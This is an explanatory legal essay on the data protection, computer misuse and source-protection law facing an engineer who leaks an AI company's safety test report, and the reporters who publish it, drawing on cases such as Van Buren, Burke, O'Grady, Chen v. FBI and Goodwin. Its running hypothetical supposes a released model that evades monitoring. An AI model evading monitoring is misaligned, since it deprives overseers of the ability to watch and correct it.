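The United States has no general federal data protection statute. Federal laws cover particular kinds of data, such as health records held by doctors and insurers, and seldom apply to newspapers. California's consumer privacy law applies to many large businesses but protects the press's noncommercial activities. A user whose conversation is published can sue in most states for publication of private facts, but the publisher has a defence if the material is newsworthy. People named in a news story could not use a federal access request to obtain a newspaper's files.

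American publishers can face data protection claims in Europe. British data protection law reaches organisations abroad that offer goods or services to people in the UK, which could include a newspaper that sells subscriptions there. In *Pacini v. Dow Jones*, two executives living in Switzerland sued the publisher of The Wall Street Journal in London over articles from 2017 and 2018. According to the judgment, available from The National Archives, they sued six years to the day after the first article, long after the one-year limit for libel had passed. Dow Jones argued that this was a defamation claim in disguise, but the judge let it continue, according to A&O Shearman's *English court determines the “meaning” of personal data*. In 2024 the court held a separate hearing on what the articles meant.

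### What the engineer risks

In the UK, the engineer risks prosecution under section 170 in every version where they leak the file, including version A, where they could lawfully open the report but the company did not consent to its disclosure. The penalty is only a fine, and the journalism defence fits the facts well, so prosecution is probably a smaller risk than dismissal or a confidentiality claim.

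The users' conversations make the engineer's case more serious. In 2014 Andrew Skelton, an auditor at the supermarket chain Morrisons with a grudge over a disciplinary warning, posted payroll data on nearly 100,000 colleagues online and sent copies to three newspapers, none of which published it. He was jailed for eight years for fraud, computer misuse and the data protection offence. Skelton exposed no wrongdoing, so the engineer's case is very different, but a prosecutor would mention him if the engineer took thousands of conversations when ten would have proved the point.

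An engineer who copies data for their own purposes may also become a controller, with the legal duties this brings, and the affected people could then sue the engineer as well as the company. The company may have to notify the regulator of the leak within 72 hours, which gives it a respectable reason to investigate who took the file, even if its real concern is embarrassment.

### What the publisher risks, and what redaction changes

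A British publisher can rely on the exemption to report that the model evaded monitoring and to name the senior people who approved the release, since the ICO accepts that senior figures in large companies can generally expect more scrutiny of their work. Junior testers' names would add little for readers, and a publisher would struggle to argue that omitting them was incompatible with the journalism. The case for quoting a user is weakest, unless the conversation itself shows the fault and a paraphrase would not.

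Redaction helps only if it makes people unidentifiable. "A member of the evaluation team" could point to one person if the team has three members, and a user who mentions their town, job and illness may be recognisable without a name. Reporters should also be careful about reversing the company's own redactions, because re-identifying people in data that a controller has anonymised can be an offence under *Offences relating to personal data* (2018), another part of the Data Protection Act. There is a journalism defence similar to the one in section 170.

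A publisher that removes the names before printing still holds the original report and must keep it secure. If the engineer removes them before handing over the report, the reporter may receive no personal data at all, and the engineer discloses much less. But a heavily edited document is harder to authenticate. The engineer could leave in the names of the executives who approved the release, which the reporter can check, and remove those of the testers and users.

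## Computer misuse law

Computer misuse laws punish people for accessing a computer, or part of one, without permission. The offence does not depend on whether the file they found matters to the public, so an engineer who breaks in can be guilty even if the story is important. A reporter who never accessed the company's systems usually commits no offence under these laws, however much the story harms the company. The three versions of the hypothetical leak differ only in how the file got out, and under computer misuse law that largely determines the outcome.

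### What the American statute forbids

Section 1030(a)(2) of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) makes it an offence to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or by exceeding authorised access. It covers almost any computer connected to the internet. Under the Act, people exceed their authorised access if they use it to obtain information they are "not entitled so to obtain", and the decision in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021) depended largely on the meaning of "so".

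The government argued that Van Buren, the police officer who searched a database in return for money, was not entitled to obtain the information for that purpose. The Supreme Court rejected this by six votes to three, in an opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett. It read the statute's word "so" as referring to the access the person had been given, not their reasons for using it. Project DISCO's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA* explains that the Court called this "a gates-up-or-down inquiry", in which a person either can or cannot enter a given part of the system. According to SCOTUSblog's *Van Buren v. United States*, someone exceeds their access by opening files, folders or databases that are off-limits to them, not by opening permitted ones for a bad reason. The majority worried that the government's reading would make criminals of employees who read the news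 on a work computer against company policy.

The opinion is less clear about what counts as a gate. A footnote, which Lawfare discusses, suggests that the test might depend on authentication, such as a password, but the opinion also leaves room for limits in contracts and policies. An AI company could therefore argue that a written rule had closed a folder to some staff, even though they could open it.

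### The engineer's access

An engineer who could open the test report for work had authorized access to it, and intending to leak the file does not change that. The engineer's position could be less certain after resigning. In *United States v. Frances Eddings* (Ambro, 2025), Jude Denis stopped working for a cancer charity after a week but could still read a board member's email through a link on her computer. She sent internal documents to a friend, Frances Eddings, who threatened to release them unless the charity paid the two women. A jury convicted both.

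The federal appeal court for Pennsylvania and neighbouring states overturned Eddings's conviction in December 2025. It held that only the employer can withdraw permission that the employer gave, so Denis's resignation did not end her access. The charity took no step to cut her off until weeks later, and no contract tied her access to her job. One judge dissented, and the ruling does not bind courts in California. AI companies can also easily get round it by writing into employment contracts that access ends with the job.

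California's computer crime law may cover conduct that the federal Act does not. Section 502 of the state's Penal Code applies to anyone who knowingly accesses a computer and, without permission, takes or copies data. In *United States v. Christensen* (2015), the federal appeal court for California held that the access need not be unauthorised. A state appeal court had read the section more narrowly in 2007, in a case about a police officer who looked people up out of curiosity. An engineer in San Francisco therefore cannot assume that *Van Buren* makes version A safe.

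Version B is much worse, because the engineer was not authorised to open the file on any reading of *Van Buren*. The colleague's consent would not necessarily help. In *United States v. Nosal* (2016), former employees of a recruitment firm persuaded a colleague who still worked there to let them use her login after the firm had cancelled theirs, and the federal appeals court for California upheld the CFAA convictions. Unlike those former employees, the engineer still works for the company, but that does not authorise them to open the file.

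The maximum sentence rises from one year to five if the person acted for private financial gain or to further another crime or a civil wrong. A prosecutor could argue that the engineer entered the system to misappropriate a trade secret. The company can also sue under the Act, as Apple is suing Jon Prosser, if it lost at least $5,000 in a year. That loss includes the cost of investigating and repairing a breach, but not sales lost because customers read about the product.

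### Files that anyone can open

In version C, the reporter downloads the file from a public page after a hacker posted it there. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), the federal appeal court for California reasoned that the ban on unauthorised access probably does not apply to websites that anyone can visit. The same reasoning helps Fortune, whose researchers read the files that Anthropic had left in an unsecured data store.

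The law is not settled, however. In 2010 Andrew Auernheimer and another man collected the email addresses of about 114,000 iPad owners from unprotected AT&T web pages. Auernheimer gave them to the news site Gawker, which reported the security flaw and was not charged. A court sentenced Auernheimer to 41 months in prison. An appeal court overturned his conviction in 2014 because prosecutors had tried him in the wrong state, so it did not decide whether opening unprotected pages was a crime.

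A leaked file can also have its own access barrier, such as encryption. In June 2024 a federal judge in Los Angeles refused to dismiss a civil CFAA claim by Hunter Biden, the son of the then president, against Garret Ziegler, a political opponent who had analysed data from Biden's laptop (Security Boulevard's *The Return of the Laptop From Hell*, 2024). Biden alleged that Ziegler had accessed an encrypted phone backup. Biden moved to drop the suit the following year, saying he could no longer afford it, so the ruling shows only that such a claim can survive an early challenge. Still, a reporter who unlocks an encrypted part of a hacker's file would be taking a risk that one who reads only the unencrypted part avoids.

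### United States v. Burke

The case that will most clarify how the CFAA applies to journalists is still undecided. Timothy Burke, a former video editor at the sports site Deadspin, found a login for a service broadcasters use to send live video. A CBS radio affiliate had accidentally posted the login on its website, according to *Grand jury issues new indictment in Timothy Burke's Fox News leaks case* (Keys, 2026). Burke recorded raw Fox News footage and passed clips to Vice News and the campaign group Media Matters for America. One clip showed antisemitic remarks by the rapper Ye, which Fox had cut from an interview with Tucker Carlson.

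Burke admits using the login and recording the feeds but denies this was a crime. His lawyers say the owner had posted a demonstration login publicly, that the service gave every user a list of the addresses of its live streams, and that anyone with an address could watch without logging in (Tuccille, *Feds Target Journalist Tim Burke With Law Intended for Hackers*). Prosecutors say he used passwords that were not his to get into protected systems.

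In May 2023 FBI agents searched Burke's home in Tampa, Florida, and the guesthouse he used as an office. They took nine computers, seven hard drives, four phones and four notebooks, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker, a project of the Freedom of the Press Foundation. In February 2024 a grand jury indicted him on 14 counts: one of conspiracy, six of accessing a computer without authorisation, five of intercepting communications and two of disclosing intercepted communications. Marco Gaudino, the alleged co-conspirator, pleaded guilty to conspiracy, helped the government and received five years' probation. Burke's lawyers deny that the two men ever worked together.

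Burke was prosecuted for how he got the footage rather than for publishing it. He first argued that the First Amendment protected him under *Bartnicki*, the intercepted call case. In April 2025 Judge Kathryn Kimball Mizelle rejected this because *Bartnicki* protects people who obtain information lawfully, and the grand jury had accused Burke of taking part in the interception (Keys, 2025, in *Ex-Deadspin editor Tim Burke loses bid to have criminal case dismissed*).

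### Why the judge dismissed half the charges

Burke had more success with a different argument against the seven interception and disclosure counts, which prosecutors had brought under the Wiretap Act of 1968. The Act defines intercepting as acquiring the contents of a communication with a device, and lists more than twenty exceptions. Mizelle's order in *United States of America v. Timothy Burke* (2025), issued in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida on 25 September 2025, depends on who must prove whether an exception applies. The government argued that it had to prove only that Burke had intentionally acquired the footage with a device, and that Burke had to raise any exception as a defence.

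Mizelle reasoned that, on that view, anyone who streams a YouTube video does what the offence describes and has to rely on an exception to avoid liability. Prosecutors could put a person on trial despite an obviously good defence, and could get warrants to search that person's email and browsing history, because a possible defence does not usually remove the grounds for a search. People might then avoid reading unpopular views. She cited a brief describing a 2023 police raid on a Kansas newspaper after a reporter used a public state website.

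Courts try to read statutes to avoid serious constitutional doubts. Mizelle therefore treated two of the exceptions as part of the offence, so prosecutors must allege and prove that the defendant was not a party to the communication and that it was not "readily accessible to the general public". The indictment alleged neither, so she dismissed the seven counts without prejudice, which allowed the government to bring them again.

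The ruling gives journalists useful but limited protection. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press had argued in *U.S. v. Burke* (2025) that the cost of a trial would itself let the government suppress critical reporting, and the order reduces that danger. However, Mizelle wrote that Congress may lawfully prohibit what Burke allegedly did, and she left the computer access and conspiracy counts in place.

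### The abandoned appeal and the new indictment

Mizelle said the government could go to trial on the remaining counts, appeal, or correct the indictment, which she suggested would hardly affect the trial. Prosecutors appealed on 27 October 2025. *Journalist Under Prosecution Sues Government For Seizing His Work* (Gosztola, 2026) reports that they obtained five extensions and never filed a brief. On 9 September 2026 they moved to drop the appeal, which Burke's lawyers say nobody had authorised. When they told the trial court five days later that they would seek new charges, the case had stood still for 322 days.

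On 8 October a grand jury issued a new indictment with 13 counts. It repeats the conspiracy and computer access counts and brings back six of the seven Wiretap Act counts, now alleging that Burke was not a party to the communications and that the system was not configured to be open to the public. The government dropped the count for disclosing the Ye interview and kept one about hurricane coverage. That may make the case look less like a punishment for embarrassing Fox, although the public interest in the Ye footage was much stronger.

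Burke's lawyers asked the court on 12 November to dismiss the Wiretap Act counts permanently. They argue that the indictment repeats the wording of the exceptions without adding any facts, and that the facts "still describe a download from an open server" (quoted in Keys, 2026, *Fox News leaker seeks permanent end to wiretap case*). Even if Burke wins the motion, he would still face the computer access counts. The trial is due to begin in Tampa on 7 December 2026, though the court has postponed it several times.

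Those counts matter most for AI leaks, because the Wiretap Act applies to communications in transit, not to a test report stored in a company folder. A reporter who found an AI company's login on a public page and used it to open the report would be in much the same position as Burke. If a jury convicts him, prosecutors will be able to argue that an owner's carelessness with a password doesn't give others permission to use it. An acquittal would set no precedent, but prosecutors may then hesitate to bring a similar case.

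The Justice Department's charging policy should have made Burke's prosecution less likely. Under the policy, prosecutors are to charge access without authorisation only if nobody with the power to grant access had authorised the defendant under any circumstances. Andrew Crocker of EFF questioned whether the indictment was consistent with the policy, but defendants cannot enforce it, so any inconsistency has no legal consequence for Burke.

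### British law without a defence

In the UK, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 treats access as unauthorised if a person neither controls access to the data nor has consent from someone who does. The Act has no public interest defence, so an engineer who obtained information through unauthorised access could raise their motives at sentencing but not as a defence. They might still argue, as Raphaël Halet did in the LuxLeaks case, that the conviction breached Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

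A reporter who only receives the file has not made a computer do anything to get into the company's data. English law also has no general offence of receiving hacked information. In *Oxford v. Moss* (1979), a court held that a student who obtained an exam paper in advance could not be guilty of stealing the information in it, because information is not property that can be stolen. The main criminal risk in just keeping the file is the offence of retaining personal data, which does have a public interest defence.

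Anyone who did gain access depends on the CPS media guidelines. Once there is enough evidence for a realistic prospect of conviction, prosecutors assess the public interest that the conduct served, then its overall criminality, and finally weigh one against the other. Overall criminality covers the harm to victims, whether the conduct was repeated or routine, any corruption or threats, the suspect's motive, and whether there was a lawful way to achieve the same result. An engineer who used the colleague's login once, took one report and asked for no money would do well on most of these points. But the company's records would point to the colleague, who could lose their job. An engineer who had never raised the problem internally would also struggle to show that there was no lawful alternative.

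### The Sky News decision

In 2008 a Sky News journalist, with managers' approval, hacked into the email accounts of John Darwin, who had faked his death in a canoe accident so that his wife, Anne, could claim on his life insurance. Sky gave the emails to the police, and prosecutors used them at Anne Darwin's trial. Sky publicly acknowledged the hacking in 2012, and in March 2013 the Crown Prosecution Service decided that a prosecution would not be in the public interest.

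The decision shows that a newsroom can escape prosecution even when one of its journalists accessed somebody else's account. It does not guarantee others the same outcome, though, and the facts were unusually favourable because the emails exposed a serious crime and Sky gave them to the investigators. The engineer's report, by contrast, exposes a lawful decision and goes straight to the public. A prosecutor would have to judge how dangerous a model that evades monitoring is, probably with advice from experts who disagree.

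Companies and individuals in England can also bring private prosecutions, and the CPS media guidelines do not bind them. The Director of Public Prosecutions can take over such a case and stop it, but the engineer would have to ask for this while already facing a charge.

### A defence for security researchers

Security professionals have campaigned for years to change the Act, because looking for a weakness in someone else's system can be a crime even if the purpose is to warn the owner. In 2020 the Criminal Law Reform Now Network, a group of academics and lawyers, proposed a wider public interest defence that would have protected journalists too. In December 2025 Dan Jarvis, the security minister, said the government was considering a narrower statutory defence for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities, as long as they meet certain safeguards, but he did not introduce a bill.

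A defence along those lines would do little for a reporter or the engineer. It would protect people who look for flaws and report them to the owner to be fixed, whereas in an AI safety leak the company already knows about the flaw and has released the model anyway. It could help an outside researcher who discovered that a company had left its files exposed, but probably only for finding and reporting the gap. Reading the files and giving a selection to a newspaper might even count against the researcher, since the defence would be built around responsible reporting to the owner.

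### Germany's offence of handling stolen data

Germany, unlike England, has a specific offence for people who receive hacked material. Section 202d of its Criminal Code, in force since December 2015, punishes anyone who acquires or passes on data that someone else obtained through an unlawful act. The data must not be generally accessible, and the person must intend to enrich themselves or someone else, or to harm another person. The maximum sentence is three years in prison.

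The section does not apply to acts that serve only to fulfil lawful professional duties. This exception expressly covers journalists who receive, evaluate or publish data as part of their work. It applies before any weighing of interests, so reporters do not have to show that the story was important. It protects them more securely than the CPS guidelines because it is written into the offence itself.

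Its weakness is that it defines a journalist as someone who works professionally on publications, broadcasts or news services. This may leave out an unpaid blogger, or a machine learning expert whom a newspaper asks to check whether the engineer's report is genuine. Journalists and press freedom groups challenged the offence for this reason, but the Federal Constitutional Court refused to hear their complaint in 2022. In practice most of these people are protected because the offence requires an intention to profit or to harm someone, which an expert checking a document usually lacks.

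The offence probably does not apply in version A, because the engineer had the report lawfully before deciding to leak it. It is more relevant in versions B and C, although data on an open forum may already be generally accessible.

### Receiving a file, asking for it and helping to get it

A reporter who takes no part in the intrusion is fairly safe in all three countries. In the dispute between Altice and Reflets.info, even the French judge who banned further articles accepted that the site had not carried out the hack. A reporter who helps with the intrusion can be as guilty as the person who carries it out. American prosecutors relied on this distinction in 2019 when they charged Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, with conspiring to break into a computer because he had allegedly agreed to help his source, the soldier Chelsea Manning, crack a password. He pleaded guilty in 2024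 to a different charge, under the Espionage Act, so no court tested the allegation.

A reporter who helps a source commits a crime only if the source does. Eddings went free because Denis's access was still authorised, so there was no offence for her to assist. A reporter who urges the engineer in version A to copy the report may face a trade secret claim but has a good argument against a federal computer charge. In version B, the same urging could make the reporter an accomplice or a conspirator, because the engineer could get the file only by entering a part of the system that was closed to them.

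In English law, that reporter could argue a defence that the engineer lacks. Section 50 of the Serious Crime Act 2007 protects a person accused of encouraging or assisting an offence if they prove that they acted reasonably in the circumstances they knew of. The court considers how serious the offence was and what the person was trying to achieve. A reporter could argue that they were trying to warn the public about a dangerous model, but the defence would be hard to win if the engineer could have described the test from memory.

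A reporter who learns about the borrowed login only afterwards can still be at legal risk. Sources often supply documents over weeks, and if the reporter knows how the engineer got the first one and asks for another, the request concerns a future offence. Asking what the tests found, how the company reacted and who approved the release carries much less risk, because the engineer can answer without going back into the system.

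## How sources are identified and what protects them

The defences that protect a publisher do little for a source whom the company can identify. In the LuxLeaks case the court acquitted the journalist, but PwC had already traced Raphaël Halet through an internal investigation and dismissed him. In most American states an employer can dismiss someone without giving a reason, so an AI company can dismiss the engineer on suspicion, without proving that the test report was a trade secret or even that the engineer leaked it. Anonymity therefore protects the engineer more than most of the defences do. The law helps mainly by letting journalists refuse to name their sources, which does not stop the company from finding the source in other ways.

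### The company's own investigation

To find leakers, OpenAI's security team reportedly uses a version of ChatGPT that can read internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, which summarises a February 2026 story in The Information, the team feeds it a news article, and it suggests which files or channels contained the published information and who had access to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way.

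A tool like that would work best if the reporter had quoted the engineer's report word for word, and would probably help less if the reporter had paraphrased a finding that many people at the company had discussed. It also identifies suspects without proving who the source was, so a colleague who opened the report that week could lose their job by mistake. In version A of the hypothetical leak, where the engineer had access for work, the logs would show the engineer as one authorised reader among several. In version B, they would show the colleague whose login the engineer used, and that colleague would have a strong reason to help the investigators.

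American law puts few limits on these searches. The Stored Communications Act protects stored emails and messages, but it allows access by the service provider and by anyone who has a user's consent. Companies usually obtain that consent through their employment policies. The Act forbids a company to break into the engineer's personal email account. California also generally bars employers from demanding to see personal accounts, although they may ask for material relevant to an investigation of misconduct.

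European employers have to do more to justify monitoring their staff. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a company had dismissed an engineer after reading personal messages he sent from a work account. The European Court of Human Rights ruled that Romania had violated his right to privacy because its courts had not checked whether the company had warned him about the nature and extent of the monitoring, or whether a less intrusive method would have worked. Data protection law in the EU and the UK also requires monitoring to be proportionate. An employer could easily defend checking who opened one leaked file, but would find it much harder to defend running every employee's messages through a language model after each unwelcome article. An English tribunal can still accept evidence that a company gathered improperly, so an employee with a good privacy complaint could still lose their job.

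### Apple's subpoenas in O'Grady

If a company can't identify a leaker itself, it can sue an unknown defendant and use the lawsuit to demand evidence from others. Apple tried this in December 2004, after two websites, PowerPage and Apple Insider, described an unreleased device for recording music, code-named Asteroid. Much of the information seemed to come from a slide file marked as confidential. Apple sued an unnamed "Doe 1" and got permission to serve subpoenas, which are orders to hand over documents or testify, on the websites. It also subpoenaed the company that hosted PowerPage's email, whose owner had contacted Apple's lawyers to say that many messages in the account mentioned Asteroid.

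The trial judge compared such publishers to dealers in stolen goods and let the email subpoena go ahead. The appeal court reversed him on three grounds in *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (Rushing, 2006).

The court held first that the Stored Communications Act forbids an email provider to disclose the contents of messages in response to a subpoena in a private lawsuit. This protects publishers even when their provider is willing to cooperate. However, the Act does not stop a provider from giving a private company records of who wrote to whom and when, which may be all the company needs.

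The second ground was California's shield law. Under the state's constitution, judges cannot punish a publisher, editor or reporter for contempt of court for refusing to reveal sources or unpublished material. Apple argued that the websites had merely copied its slides and were not practising legitimate journalism. The judges declined to decide which journalism is legitimate and held that the law covers news websites as well as print. A small newsletter that published the engineer's findings could rely on this ruling.

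Finally, the court applied a constitutional privilege that depends on five factors: whether the journalist is a party to the case, whether the information is central to the claim, whether the company has exhausted other ways of getting it, how important confidentiality is, and how strong the claim looks. The third factor decided the outcome, because Apple's investigators had interviewed 29 employees who knew about the slides but had not questioned any of them under oath. Nor had Apple explained whether its logs would show that someone had printed the file or copied it to a disc. Rushing also objected to companies suing unnamed people only to find out whom to discipline, which he said used the courts as "a tool and adjunct of an employer's personnel department".

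On the fourth factor, Apple had claimed that the public has no right to know a company's trade secrets. Rushing answered that businesses may have secret practices that endanger a whole industry or community, and that timely disclosure could prevent harm to thousands of people. That reasoning applies better to a report about a faulty AI model than to one about a music accessory. Apple did not appeal and withdrew the lawsuit in January 2007, according to the Digital Media Law Project's *Apple v. Does* (2007).

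### How a company could get round O'Grady

The ruling protects the engineer less than the publisher because it pushes the company to investigate its own staff first. An AI company that questioned all its staff under oath and examined every log might identify the engineer without seeking information from the reporter. If that failed, the factor that defeated Apple would favour the company.

A company could also sue the publisher directly. Apple had not sued PowerPage or Apple Insider, and the court refused to treat them as defendants. Apple did sue a third site, Think Secret, which closed in 2007 under a settlement without revealing its sources. California judges cannot use contempt to make a publisher that is being sued name its source, but they can impose other penalties, such as deciding a disputed point against it. Journalists may also lose the shield law's protection in a criminal trial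 if the defendant shows a reasonable possibility that their information would materially help the defence. Prosecutors have no equivalent exception.

The easiest way to avoid California's shield law is to sue in federal court under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, because federal judges apply federal privilege law to federal claims. In *Crowe v. County of San Diego* (2003), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California explained that the journalist's privilege is absolute under California law but only qualified in the federal courts there, so a litigant in federal court can overcome it by showing enough need.

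### Catherine Herridge's fines

The federal privilege has not been enough to protect Catherine Herridge, a former Fox News reporter. In 2017 she reported on an FBI investigation into Yanping Chen, a scientist who ran an online university. Prosecutors never charged Chen, who sued the FBI and other agencies under the Privacy Act, which restricts the government's disclosure of records about individuals. In 2022 Chen subpoenaed Herridge to find out who had leaked her file. Herridge refused to answer, and in February 2024 Judge Christopher Cooper held her in contempt and set a fine of $800 a day, which he suspended while she appealed.

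The federal appeal court in Washington ruled against Herridge in *Chen v. FBI* (Katsas, 2025). Under its precedents, a litigant in a civil case can overcome the privilege by showing that the source's identity is central to the claim and that they have exhausted reasonable alternatives. Chen had questioned 18 current and former officials under oath, obtained written statements from 22 and issued more than a dozen other subpoenas. Herridge did not dispute that Chen had met both conditions. She argued that the judges should also weigh the public importance of protecting sources against Chen's interest in winning perhaps as little as $1,000. The judges held that an earlier ruling did not allow this. They accepted only that the privilege should survive if the underlying claim is frivolous, and found that Chen's was not.

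The Supreme Court refused to halt the fines on 2 July 2026, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh would have halted them, according to the Associated Press' *Supreme Court declines to halt $800-a-day fine for ex-Fox News reporter* (2026). Chen then asked Cooper to raise the fines and to forbid anyone to help Herridge pay them, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Chen v. FBI* (2024). Cooper instead suspended the fines again in August, pending Herridge's petition to the Supreme Court, and refunded the $14,400 she had paid. On 2 December, the justices were expected to decide that week whether to hear the case, according to City Journal's *Catherine Herridge and What's at Stake for Investigative Journalism*. Stern (2026) warns in *Journalists Could Be Forced to Out Their Sources* that if they decline, the fines will resume and Cooper could eventually jail her.

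An AI company could subpoena a journalist to identify a leaker, as Chen did. The leaker's name is central to a trade secret claim against an unknown leaker, and a thorough internal investigation would do much to show that the company had exhausted other ways of finding it. Under the rule in Washington, a judge would then have no reason to consider how dangerous the model was. Filing the lawsuit in San Francisco would not necessarily avoid that rule, because the federal court where a journalist must comply normally decides disputes over the subpoena. For a reporter based in Washington, that could be the court there.

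Nearly every state has some kind of shield law, as Wyden (2024) told the Senate, but there is no federal one. The PRESS Act, which Senator Ron Wyden sponsored, would stop federal courts from forcing journalists to reveal sources. The version reintroduced in 2023 made exceptions for terrorism against the United States, imminent violence and offences against minors, according to MediaPost's *PRESS Act to Protect Journalists And Sources Reintroduced In Congress*. A trade secret claim fits none of these exceptions. A company might argue that a model's ability to evade monitoring threatens violence, but it would have to make that claim about its own product. The House passed the bill by voice vote in 2024, but the Senate never approved it. The Freedom of the Press Foundation was still campaigning for it in 2026.

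### Subpoenas to people outside the dispute

Sources also talk to campaigners, who may keep lists of them. In 2025, during its litigation with Elon Musk, OpenAI subpoenaed the Midas Project, a small nonprofit that monitors AI companies, for its communications with journalists, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. The founder, Tyler Johnston, later said OpenAI had also asked about "every former employee we had spoken to" and what the group had told them. Futurism, which quoted him, reported that at least seven nonprofits had received subpoenas.

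Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended a similar subpoena to Encode, another advocacy group. He said Encode had sided with Musk and OpenAI wanted to uncover conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. Asking about such ties is legitimate in a lawsuit between rivals, but a list of every former employee who had spoken to a campaign group goes well beyond that. Such a list would help any company looking for leakers, whatever OpenAI intended.

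An advocacy group has weaker protection than a newspaper. California's shield law covers people connected with a periodical publication, so a group that publishes regular news could cite *O'Grady*, but one that mainly lobbies could not. A lobbying group might instead rely on the First Amendment right to associate privately, which federal judges in California have applied to campaigners' internal messages. That right applies less clearly to conversations with an engineer who does not belong to the group. An engineer who asks a nonprofit for help finding a reporter may therefore create a less protected record than one who contacts the reporter directly.

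Publishers can also receive demands from someone who is suing the company they wrote about. In June 2024 the technology news site 404 Media reported on a leaked Google database that recorded six years of potential privacy and security problems. Ken Paxton, the Texas attorney general, was already suing Google over biometric data. In October he subpoenaed the site for the database, all unpublished drafts, and every document or communication the reporter had relied on.

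404 Media had not published the full database because it contained personal information about potentially thousands of people. It objected that the subpoena was oppressive and that California's shield law protected the material. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker (2024) records the objection but no ruling. Texas settled its privacy suits against Google for $1.375 billion in May 2025 (Casady, 2025, *Texas Reaches $1.375B Settlement with Google in Data Privacy Suits*), so it presumably had little further use for the documents.

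Regulators and people suing an AI company would have the same interest in its log of safety incidents. They might want to use the engineer's report for purposes the engineer supports, but the company's lawyers would also see the file and the messages around it once those became evidence.

### Grand juries and the 2026 subpoenas

Journalists have the least protection when federal prosecutors question them. In *Branzburg v. Hayes* (1972), the Supreme Court rejected any privilege for reporters before a grand jury, the panel that decides whether to bring criminal charges. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the federal appeals court for California still refuses the privilege in cases like *Branzburg* and upheld a contempt finding against an academic author in 1993. State shield laws do not bind federal grand juries. An AI company that persuaded the FBI to treat a leak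 as trade secret theft or hacking could therefore benefit from powers it lacks as a private litigant.

For years the main restraint was the Justice Department's own policy against using subpoenas to identify journalists' sources. Pam Bondi, then attorney general, rescinded it in April 2025. In March 2026 the department subpoenaed The Wall Street Journal and its reporters, reportedly over an article on warnings to President Trump about the risks of a long war with Iran. It also subpoenaed a Washington Post reporter that spring. Both newspapers challenged the subpoenas in sealed proceedings, and the department withdrew them before the judge ruled, according to the U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *DOJ subpoenas Wall Street Journal amid internal leak investigation* (2026).

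In July the Justice Department subpoenaed several New York Times reporters who had written about security problems with the new Air Force One. The U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *NY Times national security reporter subpoenaed by DOJ* (2026) describes an armed FBI agent serving one of them in his driveway at about 9 p.m. Investigators had also asked phone companies for the reporters' call and text logs. The subpoenas for phone records also extended to the journalists' relatives, according to a letter from senators published by Senator Schiff's office (2026).

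NPR's *Justice Dept. drops 'New York Times' subpoenas under pressure from judge* (2026) reported that on 23 July Judge Arun Subramanian said he would quash the *New York Times* subpoenas if the Justice Department did not withdraw them. He told the government that "Subpoenas are the last step. Not the first step". The department withdrew them the same day, but it could still reissue them after investigating further.

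These withdrawals spared the reporters from testifying but created no binding precedent. They also could not undo any earlier search of phone records. If a log shows forty calls between a reporter and one engineer in the week before an article, investigators can identify the engineer as the likely source without the reporter's testimony.

The Privacy Protection Act of 1980 also forbids searches for a journalist's reporting material in most circumstances, as the Committee to Protect Journalists' *CPJ endorses updated reporter privacy protection bill* (2026) explains. One exception applies when investigators have probable cause to believe that the journalist committed the crime to which the material relates. Receiving or keeping the material does not normally count as such a crime, but it can if the material contains national defence information.

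### If AI work becomes classified

If the government classified the engineer's work, the Espionage Act of 1917 would replace most of the law described so far. The Act makes it a crime to give documents relating to the national defence to someone who is not entitled to receive them, with up to ten years in prison for each offence. The Act has no public interest defence, and judges have generally stopped defendants from telling juries why they leaked. Read literally, it also applies to a reporter who keeps or publishes the documents. The government has never convicted a traditional news organisation under the Act, though Julian Assange's guilty plea in 2024 has made the possibility less remote.

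A report on a chatbot for the general public is very unlikely to count as national defence information, but a test of a version built for the military might, as might an evaluation of whether a model could help an enemy attack American networks. An engineer could therefore breach a contract by leaking information about one project and commit a serious felony by leaking information about another at the same company. The Freedom of the Press Foundation reported that Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, has announced a joint task force with the Justice Department to prosecute leaks to the press, which increases the risk of an investigation. The UK's Official Secrets Act 1989 has no public interest defence.

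### Section 10 and Goodwin

English law starts from a stronger presumption in the journalist's favour. Under section 10 of the Contempt of Court Act 1981, a court cannot require someone to disclose the source of information in a publication for which they are responsible. It can do so only if it finds disclosure necessary for one of these purposes:

- The interests of justice: a company can use this exception when it wants to sue or dismiss a disloyal employee, even if it has no lawsuit under way.
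- National security: in 1983 The Guardian obeyed a court order to return a leaked memo about the arrival of American cruise missiles. Markings on the photocopy led investigators to Sarah Tisdall, a Foreign Office clerk, who went to prison.
- The prevention of disorder or crime: officials need not point to a particular future offence. In 1988 a court fined Jeremy Warner, a financial journalist, £20,000 for refusing to help inspectors who were investigating insider dealing.

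An AI company would rely on the first exception, which the European Court of Human Rights narrowed in *Goodwin v. the United Kingdom* (1996). William Goodwin, a trainee journalist at The Engineer magazine, received a phone call about a software company's financial problems. The information came from a confidential business plan that had gone missing. The company obtained an injunction against publication, and the English courts ordered Goodwin to hand over his notes so the company could identify his source. When he refused, they fined him £5,000.

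The Strasbourg court found a violation of Article 10 by eleven votes to seven. It held that an order to reveal a source needs "an overriding requirement in the public interest". The injunction had already protected most of the company's interests, and its remaining wish to identify a disloyal employee did not outweigh the protection of sources. This would matter a great deal to the engineer, because an AI company would also want the name to identify a disloyal employee.

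English courts have sometimes ordered disclosure since then. In 2002 the House of Lords upheld an order against the Daily Mirror, which had published medical records of the murderer Ian Brady from a secure hospital. The Mirror's contact was another journalist, Robin Ackroyd, who refused to name his source. The hospital sued him, and he won in 2006, partly because the source had not acted for money. The engineer's case would be closer to Ackroyd's if the leak were unpaid and contained only the safety finding, but leaking users' conversations would make it more like the Mirror's.

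A company can also seek a court order for the leaked document itself and examine it for clues to the source, as the government did with Tisdall's memo. In *Financial Times v. the United Kingdom* (2009), the Strasbourg court applied *Goodwin* to such an order, although it was uncertain whether the source had acted in good faith.

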